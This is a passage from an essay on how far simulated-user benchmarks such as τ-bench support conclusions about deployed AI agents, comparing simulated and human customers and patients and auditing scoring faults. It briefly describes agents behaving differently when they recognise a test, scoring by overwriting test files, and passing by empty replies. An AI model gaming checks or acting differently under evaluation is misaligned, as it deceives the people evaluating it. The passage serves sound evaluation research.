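In a τ-bench run, the agent is real and only its surroundings are simulated, so its behaviour appears in line 1 of the argument as an observation. A crash test similarly uses a real car with a dummy for a driver. Engineers observe how the car crumples and infer what would have happened to a person.

One benefit is that the observation still holds if the premises fail. If the retailer discovers that the simulated customers are nothing like hers, she has to give up the conclusion about 75% of her customers, but the agent still exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard before asking about his thermostat. By contrast, if the pendulum's angle rule is false, all that remains is a statement about how an imaginary pendulum would move.

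The mixed character also means the argument needs a same-behaviour premise, which states that the system behaves in the test as it would in real use. A language model works from all the text it receives, which may include signs that it is in a test, such as a customer with a placeholder email address. A pendulum or a car in a crash test doesn't respond to such signs.

Beisbart could split the premise about the pendulum's motion into separate rules for angle and velocity, which made it possible to find the faulty one. The rules of an agenda-based simulated user can also be tested separately. One rule might be that a customer gives his email address when asked, and the retailer could check her chat logs to see how often that happens. When a language model plays the customer, however, the steps are a vast number of multiplications, none of which corresponds to anything a customer does. The premise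 can only be that real customers reply as this model would with these instructions.

Beisbart's doubt that a black-box program counts as a simulation is about how we use the word. Whatever a designer calls her test, she needs to know what can support its premise. She can still examine the instructions, which state what the customer wants, and ask whether real customers want such things. She has to compare the model's conversations with people's to check everything the model adds, such as how much information the customer volunteers, how he reacts to a refusal and when he gives up.

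Such a comparison also applies to fewer situations than a law of nature like gravity, which works the same way when a pendulum's thread is twice as long. If the next version of the agent starts asking customers for photographs of damaged goods, earlier comparisons give little idea of whether the simulated customers will react as people do.

### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. For a simulated test, this would mean asking what the test is for, rather than only whether it is realistic. In her stricter sense, a model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a program that predicts whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level during a hurricane. The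 program has to suit the coast it represents, the forecasters who use it, their method, their circumstances and the prediction they want to make.

Parker distinguishes this from success on a single occasion, which a model can achieve even if the same method would often fail. A benchmark that once picked the better of two agents may have done so by chance. She also points out that deliberately leaving something out of a model can be useful, for instance when a scientist omits a process to see how much it contributes. Similarly, τ-bench's rule of one exchange per order can be useful in a test of forethought but harmful in a forecast.

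A model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities. In AI testing, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to the records of a single assessment. Evidence that the records are good for finding faulty test items does not show that they support conclusions about how a system behaves.

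Benchmarks add a practical difficulty, because the people who make them usually don't know what readers will use them for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose may be a poor standard when different people produce and use the data. The reader of a benchmark therefore has to do part of the validation, and she can do it only if the developers publish more than an average score. The retailer, for example, needs results for each task to work out how the agent would do with her own mix of requests.

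### Four conclusions and what they need

Four people might want different conclusions from the same set of runs. A safety engineer wants to know whether a certain failure can occur. A developer wants to know which of two agents is better. The retailer wants to know how often the agent will fail, and the retailer's lawyer wants assurance that it never reveals one customer's address to another.

The claim "this failure can occur" needs the fewest premises. The engineer has to confirm that the run worked as designed and that the agent did what the score recorded. To extend the conclusion to the help line, she also needs the premises that a real customer could plausibly write similar messages, that the system could respond similarly, and that the agent would then act the same way. She doesn't need the sampling premise, because she isn't claiming that the situation is common. The conclusion fails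 only if the situation could not arise, as when the simulated customer quotes an order number that no real customer could have seen.

A simulated test can support the claim "agent A beats agent B" even if its premises are wrong, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount for both agents. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an encouraging case from image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore overstated how often a model would be right on new pictures but were still a good guide to which model was better.

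We should be careful about expecting the same of simulated customers, because customers, unlike pictures, react to the model being tested. Suppose agent A asks simulated customers many questions and solves 75% of the tasks, while agent B asks few and solves 70%. If real customers tire of questions, A's score might fall by ten points with them and B's by only three, which would put B ahead by 67% to 65%. A comparison therefore needs the premise that no simplification favours one agent by more than the gap between their scores.

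The claim "It fails 3% of the time" needs all six premises to be nearly exact. An error of one percentage point hardly matters to a success rate of 75%, but it is a third of a failure rate of 3%. The failure rate is especially sensitive to the sampling premise. If the agent fails in 10% of exchanges and never in anything else, a test in which 30% of the chats are exchanges will show a failure rate of 3%. If exchanges make up 60% of the retailer's chats, her rate will be 6%, even though the agent behaves exactly as it did in the test.

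The claim "It does not do this" is the hardest of the four to support, because one counterexample refutes it and it can't be proved by clean runs, however many there are. Testers can only set an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

### When nothing went wrong

The rule of three gives the usual upper limit on the rate of a failure that testing did not produce. If the failure did not occur in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise think a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed.

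If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%, so the lawyer may report that the agent probably reveals an address in fewer than three chats per thousand. If the shop has 100,000 chats a month, there could still be almost 300 disclosures in that time.

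Even this modest claim assumes that the runs are independent and that the tasks include the situations that lead to the failure. But 1,000 runs of τ-bench's retail set would repeat each of its 115 tasks nearly nine times. If the agent does much the same thing each time it is given the same task, the lawyer has closer to 115 observations, and the limit rises to about 2.6%. And if the agent reveals addresses only to people who claim to be the customer's spouse, and no task contains such a claim, the test would never produce a disclosure, however many runs it included.

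The limit depends on the scoring premise, and doubles to 0.6% if the score catches only half of all disclosures. If the agent is discreet only when it recognises a test, the limit applies only to tests, and the lawyer can't use it to draw any conclusion about the help line.

The 0.3% is also easy to misuse as an estimate. A retailer who hired staff to deal with 300 disclosures a month would be preparing for the worst rate that the test hadn't ruled out. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people believed about the rate before the test and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 1,000 clean runs is about 0.1%. Another standard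 starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.05%. Both starting points are meant to be neutral, but their estimates differ by a factor of two, so Winkler and colleagues advise using whatever real information is available, such as the record of the agent's previous version.

### Whether the list is ever complete

A sceptic could object that no list of premises is ever complete. The agent may do well until two thousand customers write at once, or until customers learn from each other which phrases produce a refund. A designer who has checked six premises may feel safer than she should, because the assumption that fails is likely to be one she never wrote down.

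Part of the answer to the sceptic is that each of the six premises covers one part of the test. Any difference between the test and the help line must lie in the requests, the customers, the systems, the agent, the score or the running of the test. The rush of customers falls under the environment premise, and the refund phrases fall under the user premise. But the sceptic is right that someone still has to think of a problem before it can be placed under a premise.

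She could go further and deny that the premises can be checked separately. *Model Evaluation*, a handbook chapter by Parker with the same title as her article, lists holism among the obstacles to evaluating models, along with opacity and a shortage of observations of the real system. If the agent does worse with real customers in a real shop than in the test, the fault may lie with the simulated customers, the tools or both. Replacing one part at a time helps to separate these causes, where that is practical.

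The list is still worth writing, because the inference depends on the same assumptions whether or not anyone has written them down. Reynolds treats his five headings as a minimum that evaluators should refine when they find that a distinction matters. If the retailer learns that long messages drive her customers away, she can add message length to the descriptions of both the test and the help line, and anyone who compares them will then see the mismatch. If she doubts a premise she can't check, she can make her conclusion more modest. Missing premises weaken claims that something never happens the most, and claims that it can happen the least.

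She can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the simulation. Reynolds calls this replacement, because a study of the real setting replaces the long inference from the benchmark. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends approaching the real setting in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing more exposure to possible harm. The retailer might let the agent answer one chat in fifty while a member of staff approves each action. The customers and records in those chats are real, so she no longer needs the user premise or the environment premise. She still has to assume that these customers resemble the ones who will write next month, and that the agent would act the same way without staff approval.

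## Checking simulated users against people

Before a retailer deploys an AI agent to customers, she can test the assumption that simulated users behave like real ones. She can pay people to play the customers and keep the agent, tasks, tools, policy and scoring the same.

She can compare conduct (what the customers write and when they give up), outcomes (passes and failures) and, if her test has the simulated customer rate the agent afterwards, ratings. Outcomes bear most directly on the user premise, which only requires simulated customers to act like real ones in the respects that affect the result. A simulated customer who says "please" in every message is harmless if the agent would have cancelled the same order anyway. But conduct may explain a difference in outcomes, and a habit that is harmless with the current agent may matter with the next one.

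She should also hire two groups of people rather than one. Their results will differ somewhat, and the size of that difference shows how closely a simulation could reasonably match people's results.

### 451 people play the customer

Zhou and colleagues followed this procedure on all 165 tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The participants formed three separate groups, and each group covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. A participant read the customer's instructions in a side panel, chatted with the agent, typed a command to end the chat when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

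The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. If the 495 conversations were independent, the figure for people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is too small to explain the 14-point gap, although luck probably raised the 77.8% a little because it is the best of many results.

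The simulated customers also behaved differently. For GPT-4o, the differences looked like this:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences and added, without being asked again, that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

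Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. This plausibly explains the 14-point gap, but the study provides stronger evidence for the gap than for the explanation. The researchers didn't vary one habit at a time, so we can't tell whether the agent benefited from the extra information, the patience or something else. They also counted angry words and changes of approach across all of a customer's messages, not just those that followed an agent's error.

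GPT-5.1 also rated the agent too generously when it filled in the participants' survey for the same conversations. Its average rating was 1.11 points higher than the participants' on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

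Participants also disagreed with the benchmark's scores. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it had scored as passes. If 63.6% of the 495 runs passed, participants disputed about 127 failures and 104 passes, or nearly half of all the runs. They were not necessarily right, because they couldn't see the database. If an agent exchanged the wrong keyboard without telling the customer, the customer might well have reported a success. The disagreement doesn't invalidate the comparison between people and simulated customers, since the same score applied to both. But it does cast doubt on the scoring premise, as do known faults in τ-bench's tasks.

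The way participants were screened probably made the gap look smaller than it was. The researchers had GPT-5 read each participant's conversation and survey, and excluded participants it judged to have played the role badly or answered carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 accepted 36, and one of the researchers agreed about 34 of them. It rejected the other 15, but the researcher would have kept six of those. Some of the excluded participants must have been confused or inattentive, as some customers are, and the agent would probably have done worse with them.

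### An index of likeness

To rank the 31 simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into one number, the User-Sim Index:

index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − E) + 100 × (1 − R)) / 6

The four D terms compare simulated customers with people on style, how they give out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. E is the calibration error, the weighted average gap between success rates with simulated users and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. R is the average gap between the simulated customer's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

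Each D term averages the similarity scores of several habits. If a habit occurs at a rate of M among simulated customers and H among people, its similarity is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). Equal rates give 100. For politeness, the rates are 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most human-like simulated customer, with an index of 76.0, the average of its six terms (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). Groups of people compared with each other in the same way had an index of 92.7.

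The index averages six terms, so it can be a poor guide to any one of them. The calibration error between groups of people was 8.1 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had the same error, so it predicted people's outcomes about as well as other people did. Yet its index was only 60.3, which ranked 28th out of 31, because it didn't write like people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. A retailer who wants to forecast a success rate would do better with the Claude model, at least for this agent. The model may be less accurate with another agent, because it matched people's outcomes without behaving like them, which may mean that its errors cancelled out.

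In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such scores fall when a simulated user is plainly defective. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on websites, games and other products, and had a language model play the same users. They then sabotaged some of the simulated users. For example, one approved broken work and another favoured a particular agent.

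A good likeness score should rank a set of normal copies above a set of sabotaged ones, which would happen half the time by chance. In tests with five kinds of sabotage, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index ranked the normal set higher only 55% to 61% of the time, even when every conversation in the sabotaged set was defective.

Ending conversations too early raised the copies' likeness scores, which revealed a weakness in the team's measures of group behaviour. The normal copies talked for longer than real people, so cutting their conversations short brought the length closer to the human figure.

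These results deserve somewhat less weight because the team was proposing a rival set of measures, which detected all ten faults in a test the team had designed. The team also left out the index's terms for outcomes and ratings, and the setting was very different from customer service. Still, it isn't surprising that counting polite words fails to reveal that a customer has just accepted a broken website. Detecting that requires checking what the customer wanted and what he agreed to.

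### A calibration error worked by hand

The calibration error in the index comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who ran the other large comparison on τ-bench. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The 9-point spread they found between models playing the customer may be larger than the difference that more runs would show, because it compares the highest and lowest of four models, each run through the tasks only three times.

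For the comparison with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by success rate, from 0% to 100%. They chose three tasks at each level, 18 in all, and every participant did two harder and two easier ones.

With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. To calculate it, take the gap between people and simulated customers at each level, ignore its sign, and average the gaps. The weights are each level's share of the human conversations, which the design makes roughly equal, so each level counts for about a sixth:

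| Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants | Gap (points) | Contribution to the error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% | 50.4% on average | 9.7 on average | 6.5 |
| All six levels | 45.2% on average | 15.1 on average | 15.1 |

The third row follows from the published averages. Over those four levels, the agent's success rate averages 60% with simulated customers and about 50.4% with people, a difference of nearly 10 points. The average absolute gap is also nearly 10 points, which is possible only if, apart from rounding, the agent did no better with people at any of the four levels. So the agent did better with people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and about as well or worse on the rest.

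The simulated customers' average success rate is uninformative here, because it is 50% by design. The researchers picked the same number of tasks at each of six simulated success rates (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%). One group of participants, speakers of Standard American English, averaged 50.6%, but their calibration error was 11.7 points. If the six levels are weighted equally, this group's success rates must have been above the simulated rates by a total of about 37 points at some levels and below them by a total of about 33 points at others. These differences nearly cancel in the average, whereas the calibration error adds their sizes and divides by six.

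### How much of the error is noise

Some of this error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the researchers would then have put the task in the 0% group. When people try the same task, the agent succeeds in about a fifth of the conversations, so the simulated customers appear to have made it too hard. Similarly, if the true rate is 80%, the agent has about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five runs, and the simulated customers then appear to have made the task too easy.

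Even simulated customers that affected the agent exactly as people do would get a calibration error of 8.6 points if the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. This calculation is not in the paper. Under that assumption, a task that succeeded k times out of five has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% at the 0% level and 86% at the 100% level. The gap between the observed and expected rates averages 8.6 points over the six levels. If the true rates bunch near 0 and 100% instead, the error is lower, about 5 points for one standard U-shaped spread.

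Noise of this kind may therefore account for a third to somewhat more than half of the 15.1 points. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because at the 60% level an even spread would imply a success rate of 57% with people, and the participants' rate was 39.0%. But each level has only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of that difference.

The same calculation casts doubt on one of the paper's follow-up experiments. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven of them moved to another level, which the researchers took as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulated customer behaves. But with an even spread of true rates, we should expect about eleven tasks to move just from repeating the five runs with the old prompt.

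A designer can easily fix this by using one batch of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh batch to calculate the simulated success rate at each level. Luck in the first batch then has no effect on the second. Zhou and colleagues instead reduced the problem by sorting each task according to its average success over all 31 simulated customers.

### Differences between groups of speakers

A single simulated customer stands in for everyone, so it may represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Each age group within each dialect had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

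| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American groups is the most reliable of these results. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success. Noise in sorting the tasks can't explain the difference, because both groups did the same tasks and the researchers compared both with the same simulated rates. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%.

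The cause is less clear. The agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the comparison group. It may have misread their messages. But the recruitment tied dialect to race, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, such as how participants read instructions written in standard English.

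The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Comparisons of calibration error between small groups also need care. Forty people doing four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per level, so the success rate at each level has a standard error of around 9 points. Calibration error counts every gap as positive, so this noise makes it larger.

Telling the simulated customer to be someone from a particular country didn't reliably reduce the calibration error. When the researchers gave it a typical name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the researchers sorted the tasks again each time.

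A simulated success rate of 50% would have been about right for one group of the retailer's customers and more than 10 points too high for another.

### Why the two studies differ

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers make an agent look too good. Seshadri and colleagues found that they make it look too bad on the hardest tasks and too good on many others. The two teams used the same benchmark but made different choices about almost everything else:

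| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 165, retail and airline | 18 retail tasks, three per level |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulated customers compared with people | 31 models | GPT-4o |
| Customer's instructions | Original, with names and temperaments | Names and temperaments removed |
| Success with US participants | 63.6% | 45.2% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. In the full retail set, GPT-4o succeeds about two-thirds of the time with simulated customers, so easy tasks outnumber hard ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers consistently overestimate success on easy tasks, which will raise the average in a set made up mostly of such tasks. In a set that gives the hardest tasks a sixth of the weight, underestimates on those tasks offset some of the overestimates, and noise in sorting tasks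 by difficulty makes the underestimates look larger than they are.

The choice of simulated customer also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 between groups of people, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was 33.9. A study using only GPT-4o would not have shown how large the error can be with other models. We can't tell how much the different agents contributed, because no team has run both agents with the same people.

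The studies agree that simulated users behave differently from people. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of people's. They also judged who was to blame in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. People caused 62.2% of their failures themselves, for instance by misunderstanding something or carrying out only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures might work on the agent's tool-use errors when the agent needed to get better at noticing confused customers.

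All of these participants were playing customers. A participant returning an air purifier has just read about it in a side panel and earns the same fee whether or not the refund arrives, while a real owner knows what is wrong with it and wants her money back. The participant may forget details that an owner would know, which would make the agent's job harder than it is in a real shop, or he may put up with a slow agent that an owner would abandon. The two studies therefore measure how simulated customers differ from people playing customers, and nobody knows in which direction real customers would move the result.

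Some researchers have begun comparing simulated users with real customers. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, four annotators read 300 conversations with an education agent, 75 of them with its real customers, and marked whether each user seemed to be a person or a program. This avoids role-play but tests only how the messages read. Researchers also can't give real customers the same tasks as simulated ones, so they lose the tight control over outcomes that hired participants allow.

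Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. That way, a developer doesn't need 451 people for every new version of an agent. She should report whether the agents' ranking and her main conclusions still hold when people replace the simulated customers.

### Better prompts, newer models and trained users

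If simulated customers are too polite and forthcoming, an obvious remedy is to change their prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
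| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The customer became less polite and gave away less at the start, as intended. It also became twice as uncertain as people are, and it expressed less emotion although the prompt had asked for more. The calibration error rose by 11 points. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but correcting the habits a designer has noticed may change others. She also needs to check a revised prompt against a new group of people, since it may only fit the group whose habits inspired it.

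Stronger models were also not reliably better at simulating customers. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, had an index of 72.1, compared with 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. Within OpenAI's series, however, newer models tended to score higher.

Training a model on real users' messages seems more promising, because it doesn't depend on a designer's list of habits. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on conversations between people and ChatGPT. The assistant succeeded less often with this simulated user, and they considered the lower success rate more realistic. Zhou and colleagues included this model, UserLM-8B, among their 31. It scored 62.0 on the index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. Its average message contained 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages, and it sometimes took the assistant's role and introduced itself as a customer-service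 agent.

The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and the three other models trained to imitate people than it did with human users (63.6%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, since the models did not behave especially like humans. If they are right, a lower success rate is not in itself a sign of realism, because an agent will also fail if the simulated customer can't remember what he came for. τ-bench requires a customer who keeps track of order numbers and fallback options, but UserLM-8B may still be the better choice for the open-ended chats on which its developers trained it, where the user has only a vague aim.

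SimulatorArena, a 2025 project by Dou and colleagues, offers more encouraging evidence from maths tutoring and writing. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the project measured how well ratings from simulated users agree with ratings from people. Zhou and colleagues report that it covered 909 conversations and 18 assistants, and that simulated users agreed better with people when they had profiles of the users they were imitating. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues later compared six simulated users on real working sessions. They found that SimulatorArena's came closest to reproducing real users' ranking of the agents, but that their own was better at imitating people's behaviour. A developer choosing between two agents may therefore need a different simulated user from a researcher studying how people talk.

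### Deciding whether to trust an answer

In customer service, the agent does the work and the customer mainly supplies information, but in many other uses the person has to decide what to do with the AI's answer. Rel-A.I., an experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2025), measured this decision by showing 50 participants a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and having them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

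In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as participants. They compared reliance rates for 15 combinations of five school and university subjects and three degrees of confidence. People relied on the answer 83% to 90% of the time after a confident opening and 6% to 15% after a doubtful one. The closest model, Mistral Small, also relied more on confident answers, but only 33% to 53% of the time. Its 15 rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

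Mistral Small was a poor guide to the subjects in which people trust AI more, even for a researcher who doesn't need the exact rates. Its differences between subjects were wrong by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that trust is the same in every subject would have given a smaller error, 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have differed from the first by about 3.5 points.

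A prompt with varied personalities again had mixed results. For Phi 3.5 mini, a small model, it cut the average error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu tested only open models of modest size, on a single choice with no conversation. They also had to guess which questions had gone with which openings, because the original records are not public, and they state that AI research agents did a substantial part of the work. Their result is a reason for caution about these models but provides little evidence about the strongest ones.

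### Simulated patients

Developers of medical chatbots have used simulated patients for some years. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) compared its simulated patient with people acting as patients and concluded that the simulator could play the role reliably. The comparison covered behavior, such as how much information the patient gave in reply to a question, but didn't establish whether a chatbot that helps simulated patients also helps people.

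*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated patients. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. They asked them to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, ten times for each combination of chatbot and problem.

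| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Simulated patients chose an action about as well as the chatbots did alone, so apparently little information was lost between the two models. When people used the chatbots, information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something the chatbot needed. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people then didn't include it in their answer.

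Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and problem, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Running each combination a hundred times would have added little because the simulated patients behaved so similarly. Real people given the same description asked different questions and drew different conclusions.

The simulation didn't even reliably predict which problems people would find hard. When simulated patients' success rate in choosing an action was 10 points higher on one problem than on another, people's was only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, simulated patients' success rates had no relation to people's.

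The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so they didn't feel the fear that might make someone with real chest pain more or less careful. But the simulated patients used the same chatbots and had the same problems as the people, and relying on them would have changed the study's conclusion. The control group, who looked up the symptoms themselves, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. If Bean and colleagues had compared that figure with the simulated patients' 60.7%, they would have reported that the chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them, when the people who used one did worse than the control group.

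## Checking the simulated environment and the score

A test can give the wrong success rate even when people replace the simulated customers, because a task may have a faulty answer key or a tool may break halfway through a run. The execution premise is that the test ran as designed, without faults like these. The designer should check this premise first, because a broken task distorts every comparison that uses it.

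*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything, because it could overwrite the test files without the password to the archive they were in.

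### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks contain a request that the agent has to refuse, such as a ticket change that the rules forbid. In these tasks, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

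Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks ask for information and are scored by checking the agent's messages for an exact string from the database. An agent that pasted the entire database into the chat would pass these tasks too, even though it would reveal every customer's details.

Refusing improper requests is a real part of a clerk's job, so the tasks are reasonable. But an agent that says nothing gets the same score as one that refuses. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the airline tasks, including the 38% that call for a refusal. It has passed only (60 − 38) / 62, or about 35%, of the others. The same calculation lowers the retailer's 75% only to 73%, so this fault hardly matters to her. A designer can fix it by requiring the agent to tell the customer that it can't grant the request, and by reporting the refusal tasks separately.

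### Errors by the simulated customer

The simulated customer can also spoil a run by departing from its instructions. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example when the customer asked for something that contradicted its goal.

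| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

If the simulated customer ruins 12% of retail runs, even a perfect agent will pass only about 88%. An agent that scores 75% would then have passed about 85% of the runs the customer didn't ruin. But the 12% comes from six errors in 50 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%, and the corrected success rate from about 79% to 98%. A designer making this correction needs to read many more than 50 transcripts from her own test.

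The correction also assumes that the customer's errors only hurt the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, has a separate category for errors that help the agent succeed when it shouldn't. A simulated Yusuf Rossi who reminded the agent to exchange both items in one call would be making such an error, and someone who read only the failed runs would miss it.

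Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the design of the simulated customer, who has a simulated phone. When the agent asks him to check the status bar, he calls a tool that reports what the bar shows, so he doesn't need to make up an answer. Total errors fell from 20 in 50 retail conversations to eight in 50 telecom ones, which is unlikely to be luck, but critical errors fell from six to three, which could be. It is also easier to verify that a customer who always reads his phone correctly works as designed than to validate him as a model of real callers. Real callers misread status bars, and an agent that never encounters this in testing may handle it badly.

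### Tasks that stop working

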